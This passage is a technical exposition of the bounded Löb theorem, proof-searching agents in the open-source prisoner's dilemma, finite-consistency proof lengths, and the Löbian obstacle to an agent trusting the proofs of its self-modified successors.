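Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs, which appeared in a journal in 2019. It covers a whole family of sentences p(1), p(2), p(3) and so on. This is the form that Critch and colleagues use:

**Bounded Löb theorem.** Let S be a proof system that meets the four conditions below, and let f be an increasing computable function that grows faster than log k. Suppose S proves, for all k above some number, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)". Then S proves p(k) for all k above some possibly larger number.

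The conditions on S are:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k characters, as binary notation does. (PA normally writes 5 as five successor symbols and a zero, which would take far too much space.)
- It allows abbreviations inside proofs.
- There is a constant e such that S can verify any proof of n characters with another proof of at most e·n characters.

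When f(k) = k, the proof follows that of Löb's theorem but keeps track of proof lengths. Let m be (log k)², rounded to a whole number. For large k, m is much smaller than k but much larger than log k. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ for which S proves ψ(k) ↔ (□ₘψ(k) → p(k)). S then proves each of these lines for all large k.

1. □ₘψ(k) → □ₖp(k). Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most m characters. A few more lines turn it into a proof of □ₘψ(k) → p(k). By the fourth condition, □ₘψ(k) also has a proof, of at most about e·m characters. Together they prove p(k), and their total length is a fixed multiple of (log k)², which is less than k.
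2. □ₖp(k) → p(k), by supposition.
3. □ₘψ(k) → p(k), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ψ(k), from line 3 and the equivalence for ψ.
5. □ₘψ(k). Line 4 has a single proof that covers all large k. To get a proof for one particular k, we only have to insert that number, which adds a fixed multiple of log k characters. The total is less than m.
6. p(k), from lines 3 and 5.

For DUPOC, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". If this sentence has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates. S can derive this from the code, so it proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k. By the theorem, S then proves p(k) for all large k. Since S is sound, DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself for these k. The proof avoids endless nesting because ψ(k) refers to its own proof.

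By the same argument, CUPOD(k) defects against itself for large k, although its default is the friendlier one.

### Which opponents, and at what cost

Agents with different code and different limits can also cooperate. Critch calls an agent *G-fair* if it cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation can be proved in at most k + G(n) characters, where n is the length of the opponent's source code. G(n) is included because proofs about longer programs have to be longer. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate once both limits are large enough.

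Critch and colleagues also describe a randomized variant of DUPOC, which looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, the probability that two such agents both cooperate is at least 2q − 1. With q = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.8, and the probability is 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

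The theorem does not establish how long the search takes. Trying all strings in alphabetical order takes exponential time, but DUPOC(k) looks for a proof of only one sentence, so the order does not affect what it does. A designer could put the proof of mutual cooperation first, and two copies would then finish almost at once. A large k therefore need not make a successful search slow. Against DefectBot, however, a plain search fails only after trying every string up to the limit.

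### Why failed searches are harder to certify

If a search succeeds, the proof it found can be turned into a proof that the search succeeds, which by the fourth condition is at most about e times as long. A failed search provides no such starting point, and the obvious way to prove that it failed is to list every string of up to k characters and show that none of them is the required proof. With an alphabet of 100 characters there are more than 100ᵏ such strings, so this proof is far longer than k characters.

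Shorter proofs may exist, but they cannot always fit within k. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with AntiBot, a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against itself. AntiBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound system therefore has no such proof, so AntiBot defects. The system can prove this by checking the run, but every such proof is longer than k characters.

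AntiBot is designed to cause trouble. The more important case is an ordinary search for a proof of something plainly false, such as DUPOC(k)'s search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates. The length of the shortest proof that this search fails depends on an older problem in logic.

Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction". PA does not prove that it is consistent, but it does prove Con(n) for each particular n, because this only requires a finite check. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked how long such proofs have to be. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reviews what is known:

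- Friedman showed that a theory's shortest proof of its own Con(n) has at least about n^ε characters, for some ε above 0.
- For proof systems with a rule that lets one name an object already known to exist, there is a better lower bound, of the order of n/log²n.
- Pudlák showed that the shortest proof is never longer than some polynomial in n, which answered Friedman's question. Checking every string would take exponential length, so there are large shortcuts.

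The lower bounds adapt Gödel's own argument to finite proofs, with a sentence that, like AntiBot, refers to proofs about itself.

Proving Con(n) and proving that a search failed are almost the same task. If a contradiction had a proof slightly shorter than k characters, every search with limit k would succeed, because anything follows from a contradiction. So a proof that one search failed also gives a proof of Con(n) for an n slightly below k. Conversely, if φ has a short refutation, then Con(n) for an n slightly above k implies that φ has no proof of at most k characters.

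The theory can prove DUPOC(k)'s failure against DefectBot in about k characters only if it can prove Con(n) in about n characters. The known bounds do not settle whether it can, because the lower bound, n/log²n, is less than n and the polynomial upper bound may be much greater.

According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Pudlák conjectures that a theory T has no proofs of polynomial length for the finite consistency of T plus the axiom "T is consistent". If he is right, an agent that reasons in PA can certify failed searches in PA by raising its limit polynomially, but a polynomial increase is not enough for failed searches in PA+1. A proof of the conjecture is probably far off, since according to Pudlák it would also establish P ≠ NP. Whether P ≠ NP is the main open problem of computational complexity, and it asks whether some problems are harder to solve than their solutions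 are to check.

### Chicken rules and optimality with limited proofs

With a high enough limit, Nesov's finite version of the chicken rule protects an agent against its own spurious proofs, but it may make the agent harder for others to predict. If the theory is sound, the rule's proof searches all fail, but a second agent with the same limit may be unable to prove within that limit that the first one gets past the rule. A second agent with a much higher limit can make the prediction, because the searches are finite and PA can prove that they fail. PA cannot prove that an oracle agent gets past its chicken rule.

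In 2014, Easwaran, Fallenstein and Soares proved an optimality theorem for UDT with a limit on proof length. Fallenstein mentioned it when publishing the version without a limit, but said the limited version was more complicated and left the details for a later post.

The central step of the unlimited proof carries over easily. Suppose that the payoff depends only on the action, and that the agent can prove each action's true payoff in at most k characters. An agent that searches from the best outcome down then gets the best attainable outcome, and it needs no axioms beyond PA.

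The assumption that the proofs fit within the limit can fail, as an "evil" problem shows. Suppose the world contains a copy of the agent, with the same limit k, and pays 10 for acting differently from the copy and 5 for acting the same. PA can prove what the copy does by checking its finite run. But if this proof were well under k in length, the agent would find it and act differently from its own copy, which is impossible. So the proof is too long for this agent. An agent with a high enough limit, facing the same copy, finds the proof and gets 10. Raising the limit therefore helps here as stronger axioms helped modal UDT.

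### Machine-checked results

When proof length is limited, the level method from modal logic is not enough to work out a game, because it does not give the lengths of proofs. In 2022, Critch and colleagues could not say whether all of the modal agents have bounded versions, and they listed ten open problems. Two works from 2026 use Lean, a programming language for formal proofs whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step.

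The workshop paper *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* formalizes nine programs that search for bounded proofs about each other. They make 45 pairings, including each program against itself, and people wrote Lean proofs of the outcomes by hand. An automated pipeline that turns ordinary-language descriptions of strategies into verified theorems then proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again on its own.

The preprint by Duclaux and colleagues covers twelve programs. Language models wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, while the human authors designed the definitions and theorem statements. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so it matters little who or what wrote them. But the kernel cannot check whether the definitions mean what the authors intend. Readers have to judge that, and the preprint lists the ten definitions that everything depends on, in addition to an existing library of formal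 logic.

Critch's theorem applies to any proof system that meets the four conditions. Duclaux and colleagues instead fix one system, S, and prove the bounded Löb theorem for it without assuming any of the conditions. Their main achievement here is to prove a weaker form of the last condition. They show that S can verify a proof of n symbols in a number of symbols bounded by a polynomial of degree 16 in n, though they don't prove the stronger bound of e·n. This step alone takes about 96,000 lines.

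The weaker bound is enough because the argument only verifies very short proofs. In the derivation above, m is (log k)², so m¹⁶ is (log k)³², which is less than k for all sufficiently large k. If we ignore constant factors and use base-2 logarithms, "sufficiently large" means above 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. A different choice of m would lower this number, and the true threshold may be much smaller, but the theorem does not give one.

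### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k) while CUPOD(k) cooperates. The same outcome is easy to confirm level by level when proof length is unlimited. At level 0 both proof searches succeed, so DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. Both searches therefore fail at every later level, where DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates by default.

When proof length is limited, symmetry alone doesn't show that DUPOC and CUPOD make opposite moves. Exchanging C and D in the code of DUPOC gives CUPOD, but Critch and colleagues noted that this doesn't exchange C and D inside the proof system. If C stands for 0 and D for 1, for example, a sentence about C could have a shorter proof than the matching sentence about D.

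Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by choosing a system in which the two actions have the same status. S is PA with an extra constant for each action and an axiom stating that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which.

1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two constants throughout. The axioms of PA do not mention them, and the new axiom turns into a reordered version of itself, which S also includes as an axiom. The result is a proof of the exchanged sentence, and it has exactly the same length.
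2. DUPOC(k) looks for a proof of "CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". Exchanging the actions, and with them the programs, turns this into "DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k)", which is what CUPOD(k) tries to prove. By step 1, either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, CUPOD(k) would defect. But DUPOC(k) would have found a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system.
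4. So both searches fail. DUPOC(k) defects and gets 3, and CUPOD(k) cooperates and gets 0.

A sentence of arithmetic normally refers to a program by a code number, and exchanging the constants leaves that number unchanged. For step 2, Duclaux and colleagues therefore construct program names that contain the constants, so that the exchange turns the name of DUPOC(k) into the name of CUPOD(k).

The result holds for every k, but it depends on the symmetry of S, so it may not hold for a system that treats the two actions differently.

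### An example that turned out to be wrong

Critch and colleagues also define programs that look for proofs of conditionals. CIMCIC(k), "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, so does my opponent". DIMCID(k), "defect if my cooperation implies defection", defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In an exercise marked as easy, they give the outcome of DIMCID(k) against CooperateBot as mutual cooperation.

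Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k, DIMCID(k) defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot. Suppose there is a proof, somewhat shorter than k, that DIMCID(k) defects. Then "if DIMCID(k) cooperates, its opponent defects" follows in a few more lines, because its antecedent is false. DIMCID(k) finds the proof of this conditional and defects. So DIMCID(k) defects if there is a short enough proof that it defects, and the bounded Löb theorem implies that it does, whatever its opponent does.

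This is the five-and-ten problem again, in which a spurious proof leads the agent to reject the better action. CIMCIC avoids it because a proof that CIMCIC(k) defects would make its conditional provable and so make it cooperate, which has the same effect as a chicken rule. CIMCIC(k) cooperates with itself and with DUPOC(k) when k is large.

The table gives the results for large k in S, with the move of the program on the left first.

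| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DUPOC | CUPOD | CIMCIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | C, C |
| CUPOD | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | open |
| CIMCIC | C, C | D, D | C, C | open | C, C |
| DIMCID | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |

### The nine undecided pairings

The twelve programs in the preprint make 78 pairings, and Duclaux and colleagues decide 69 of them. The other nine, which all involve DUPOC or CIMCIC, depend on whether a certain true sentence has a proof of at most k symbols.

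One example is DUPOC(k) against DBot, a program that runs its opponent against DefectBot and then makes the opposite move. DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC(k). To cooperate in return, DUPOC(k) would need a proof, within its limit of k symbols, that its own search against DefectBot fails. Both programs cooperate if such a proof exists; otherwise DUPOC(k) defects.

For each of the nine pairings, Duclaux and colleagues prove what happens in either case. They also show that if the proof in question fits within k symbols, then S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols, for an n slightly below k. So a proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates with DBot for large k would also settle the question about finite consistency. In the same game with unlimited proof length, FairBot defects against DBot, because PA does not prove that FairBot's search against DefectBot fails.

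The difficulty also affects PrudentBot, which needs PA+1 to test whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded version exists, and Duclaux and colleagues define one that runs both of its searches with the same limit k. This version defects against CooperateBot, as it should, but it is not known whether it cooperates with DUPOC(k) or even with itself, which is another form of the open question.

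The DefectBot test could probably use a higher proof-length limit instead of the stronger theory. By Pudlák's upper bound, a limit polynomial in k should be enough to prove that DUPOC(k)'s search fails.

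## Why such an agent cannot fully trust its own later proofs

An agent that makes more than one decision also has to reason about later agents, which may be a successor it builds, a rewritten version of itself, or the same agent at its next decision. If it acts only on proof, it needs a proof that the later agent will act acceptably. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that Löb's theorem blocks the obvious proof when both agents reason in the same theory, a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

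### What approval requires

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent with two parts. A clever but not fully trusted "suggester" proposes an action and a proof that the action is acceptable. A verifier checks the proof and takes a default action, such as doing nothing, if the proof is invalid.

```
def successor():
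    b, proof = suggest()
    if proof is a valid proof in T2 of "OK(b)": return b
    return default
```

OK(b) means that b has at least as high an expected payoff as the default. Suppose the present agent reasons in a theory T1 and considers handing over to this successor, which reasons in T2. It would like to prove the following in T1:

1. The successor returns either the default or an action b for which T2 proves OK(b), from its code.
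2. OK(default), since the default is as good as itself.
3. For every action b, if T2 proves OK(b), then OK(b).
4. So whatever the successor returns is OK.

If a successor that always took the default would be good enough, line 4 shows that this one is too. The difficult step is line 3, the claim that whatever the successor proves about its options is true. The agent wouldn't need this claim if it knew in advance which action the successor would take, but a successor that is better at finding good actions will often choose one the agent did not foresee.

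If both agents use the same theory T, line 3 requires T to prove □OK(b) → OK(b) for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions where it already proves OK(b). To approve its successor in this way, the agent would therefore need a proof that every possible action is at least as good as the default.

This problem differs from that of spurious proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves □φ → φ from the agent's code, and Löb's theorem then yields an unwanted proof about the agent's action. Here, the agent needs □φ → φ for sentences it has not proved, but PA cannot generally prove that implication for them. The chicken rule does not help, because it only removes proofs.

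An agent cannot avoid the obstacle by leaving itself unchanged, because its later self would still be a successor. Fallenstein and Soares apply this to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Such a machine cannot prove the consistency of a new version that uses the same theory. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is, because it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could accept a proof of anything and might by luck adopt the best policy.

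### Trust in a weaker theory

The simplest repair is to let the two agents use different theories. Suppose the agent reasons in PA+3, its successor reasons in PA+2, and OK(b) is a Π₁ sentence such as "the reactor does not overheat at any time step". PA+3 can then prove line 3 by the argument given earlier for Goldbach's conjecture. If OK(b) were false, PA could verify a counterexample by calculation, so a proof of OK(b) in PA+2 would make PA+2 inconsistent, which the extra axiom of PA+3 rules out.

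In the same way, an agent in PA+2 can approve one in PA+1, which can approve one in PA. The agent in PA cannot approve an agent in any of these theories, because PA does not prove its own consistency. It could still approve a successor that uses only finitely many of PA's axioms, since PA proves each finite set of its axioms consistent, but that successor is weaker still.

Each step covers Π₁ sentences but generally not others, such as those of the form "there is a number such that …". "The program eventually stops" has this form, and so does "PA+2 is inconsistent". Suppose PA+3 could prove "if PA+2 proves its own inconsistency, then PA+2 is inconsistent". PA+3 has the consistency of PA+2 as an axiom, so it could conclude that PA+2 does not prove its own inconsistency. But PA+2 fails to prove its own inconsistency exactly when PA+3 is consistent, so PA+3 would have proved its own consistency.

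Fallenstein and Soares describe a series of theories with stronger steps. It starts from ZFC, and each new theory adds, for every formula φ, the principle "for every number n, if the previous theory proves φ(n), then φ(n)". These steps cover every statement in the language, including those about what eventually happens. But each time the agent rewrites itself, it still has to move down to the previous, weaker theory, so an agent that uses the seventh extension reaches ZFC after seven rewrites.

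A designer could start from a much higher number, but if continuing to run counts as a handover, the agent uses up one theory at every decision, even when it changes nothing. An agent meant to improve itself would also have to reason in a weaker theory each time.

When proofs have a length limit, an agent and its successor can use the same theory, with a lower limit for the successor. Suppose the successor searches for PA proofs of up to k characters, and PA has a short proof that a certain action is not OK. By Pudlák's upper bound, an agent whose limit is a large enough polynomial in k can prove that the successor will not wrongly approve this action.

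### The procrastination paradox

A theory that lets an agent trust its equals can lead the agent to a plainly bad decision, as Fallenstein and Soares show with an example. An agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It does nothing if it can prove W, the statement "if I do nothing now, somebody will press the button later". Otherwise it presses the button.

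Suppose the agent trusts the proofs of its later self. It reasons as follows:

1. If I do nothing now, my later self will either press the button or do nothing.
2. If it presses the button, W is true.
3. If it does nothing, it has proved that somebody will press the button after that. I trust its proofs, so somebody will, and W is true.
4. So W is true either way, and I can do nothing.

The agent follows the same reasoning at every step, so nobody ever presses the button.

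An agent that reasons in PA does not make this mistake. If PA proved W, every agent in the series would do nothing, and W would be false. So if PA is sound, it does not prove W, and the agent presses the button at once. This differs from the case of a spurious proof, which makes its own conclusion true. Fallenstein and Soares make the same point about ZFC, where the button gets pressed because ZFC lacks trust in itself. They conclude that any good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox.

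A theory that proves its own soundness for every sentence is inconsistent, so its absurd recommendation is unsurprising. But the paradox also affects a more careful design, an endless series of theories in which each proves that the next is sound and none proves its own soundness. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if the theories in such a series extend PA, they all have only non-standard models. Each of them therefore proves something false about the ordinary numbers.

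The button example shows how this can happen without a contradiction. If the agent at step n uses Tₙ, each agent trusts the next and leaves the button alone. This design preserves trust but gives up soundness, because each agent's theory proves that somebody will press the button at some step, although nobody presses it at step 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary step. The theory is still consistent because it has a model in which the button is pressed at a non-standard step, after all the ordinary ones.

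The obstacle remains even if every real series of agents is finite. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that definitions of AI should use only finite sets, which are adequate for a finite universe and avoid the technical problems of infinite ones. A deadline prevents endless delay, because the last agent has nobody to leave the button to. But to prove that the last agent will press the button, the agent before it must prove that the last one will not find a proof that doing nothing is fine. With unlimited proof search in PA, this again requires a proof that PA is consistent.

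### Trust that lasts, for some statements

Fallenstein found a different endless series in which every theory is sound. Each theory proves that whatever the next one proves is true, but only for statements of the form "for every l, ψ(k, l)", where a computer can decide ψ(k, l) for any given k and l. An agent can use this series to justify any number of rewrites.

The restriction to this form rules out the procrastination paradox. "Somebody will press the button at some time" does not have the required form, so the agent cannot rely on its successor's proof of such a claim and has to press the button itself. "Up to time l, the AI has not destroyed the world" is a suitable ψ if the environment is computable, so each agent can still trust the next one's proof that the AI will never destroy the world.

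This covers more than safety rules. Fallenstein and Soares show that it also covers comparisons of total payoff when later payoffs count for less. Suppose the payoff at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of all the steps have a finite sum. "The new plan is worth at least as much as the old one" is then equivalent to a statement about every pair of cut-off times, one for each plan:

new plan's total up to its cut-off + all the weight after it ≥ old plan's total up to its cut-off.

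A computer can check each pair if the payoffs, the weights and their sum are computable rational numbers. This repair seems to be the most useful of the proof-based ones, but it requires the agent either to care less about later times or to pursue only goals about what never happens.

### Dropping an assumption behind Löb's theorem

We could also change the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer follows, rather than restrict what an agent trusts. Seth Ahrenbach tries this for knowledge and belief in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. With Kφ for "the agent knows φ", he keeps the counterparts of D1 (the agent knows every theorem) and D2. He drops the counterpart of D3, positive introspection (Kφ → KKφ), so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. This lets him keep the axiom Kφ → φ, the kind of self-trust that PA lacks. With Bφ for "the agent believes φ", his main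 logic also says that the agent believes whatever it knows and never believes a contradiction. Another axiom, "reasonable belief", says that if the agent believes φ, it does not also believe that it fails to know φ. He leaves out a stronger version, on which the agent believes that all its beliefs are knowledge, because it would bring back positive introspection for belief. His second logic weakens the axiom, requiring only that if the agent believes φ, it does not *know* that it fails to know φ.

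Neither logic proves Löb's theorem from its axioms, but this does not make self-trust safe. Let κ be the sentence "the agent does not know κ", so that κ ↔ ¬Kκ.

1. Kκ → κ, because whatever the agent knows is true.
2. κ → ¬Kκ, from the definition of κ.
3. ¬Kκ, from lines 1 and 2, because Kκ would imply its own negation.
4. κ, from line 3 and the definition of κ.
5. Kκ, from line 4, because the agent knows every theorem. This contradicts line 3.

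This is a version of the knower paradox, and it does not use positive introspection. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents must allow self-referential sentences, but both of his logics become inconsistent when κ is included. His soundness proof covers only the listed axioms, without any such sentence. The argument does not work for belief alone, because the agent's beliefs may be false. But an agent that does not assume its own beliefs are true has no general reason to accept the beliefs of a successor that reasons the same way.

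Ahrenbach also considers keeping positive introspection and dropping Kφ → φ. The logician Raymond Smullyan called such agents "modest" because they accept "if I believe φ, then φ is true" only when they already believe φ. PA treats its own theorems the same way, so the obstacle remains.

### Agents that do not demand proof

One reply to the obstacle is that only an agent that demands proof runs into it, since people rely on their own later judgment without first proving it sound. Hibbard proposes estimating the probability of failure and making it as low as possible, because it is difficult to prove that an AI system will behave ethically. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The rule for chaining proofs fails when "provable" is replaced with "highly probable", as in the Troll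 Bridge problem.

The reply seems right about the obstacle itself, but it does not solve the wider problem. Fallenstein and Soares expect that an agent wanting very high confidence in a later version's source code would use some kind of formal logic. They also point out that Christiano and colleagues used probabilities to get around the obstacle, but the resulting system had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

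Avoiding Löb's theorem also gives an agent no positive reason to trust its successors. Demski and colleagues look for such reasons in agents that maximize expected payoff. They say an agent trusts a later agent if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that later agent. Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem because a causal agent would rather become an agent that takes only one box.

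Trust is easy to prove for UDT when it selects a whole policy at once. If the payoff depends only on how the agent behaves, not on whether it rewrote itself to behave that way, then every policy that includes a rewrite has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without one. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though it may still do so when the two are tied. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one calculation settles every choice in advance, so no agent ever has to rely on another's judgment.

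Dai's first version of UDT selects one action at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and is told the second time that this is its second choice. Two green presses pay $10, two red presses pay $5, and a mixed pair pays nothing. If the agent thinks its other press will be green with probability p, pressing green has an expected value of 10p dollars and pressing red 5(1 − p). It therefore presses red if p is below one third, even though it would do better to press green both times.

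If the agent is certain that no such conflict arises, Demski and colleagues can prove that it does not strictly prefer to rewrite itself. They consider rewrites that fix exactly one other choice and force no further rewrites. The proof compares such a rewrite with leaving the other choice open:

1. Fixing the other choice is worth as much as already being an agent that makes that choice.
2. This is worth no more than making the best choice available there.
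3. The agent values "whatever my calculation picks as best" at least as highly as the best particular choice.
4. The agent is certain that its other choice will come from this kind of calculation, so it expects to gain nothing by fixing it.

The agent does not have to know what it will choose, which improves on the result for whole policies. But line 3 is an assumption, replacing "whatever the successor proves is true" in the original argument. Demski and colleagues admit that it is strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

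Philosophers dispute a related principle called Reflection, which says that a coherent agent's probabilities must match its estimates of its own future probabilities. According to *Reflection introspection and book* (Zollman, 2025), defenders argue that an agent violating it will accept bets on which it is sure to lose. Critics answer that this argument assumes the agent is certain of its own probabilities. Zollman finds that the disagreement depends on whether agents without this certainty are known to act reliably on their probabilities.

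The proof by Demski and colleagues also needs an agent that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Logical induction is one way to do this, but it does not fit well with UDT, which judges every choice by the agent's initial beliefs. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to calculate. Demski and colleagues suggest extra conditions on these beliefs that might lead to a better theorem, but this is still a conjecture.
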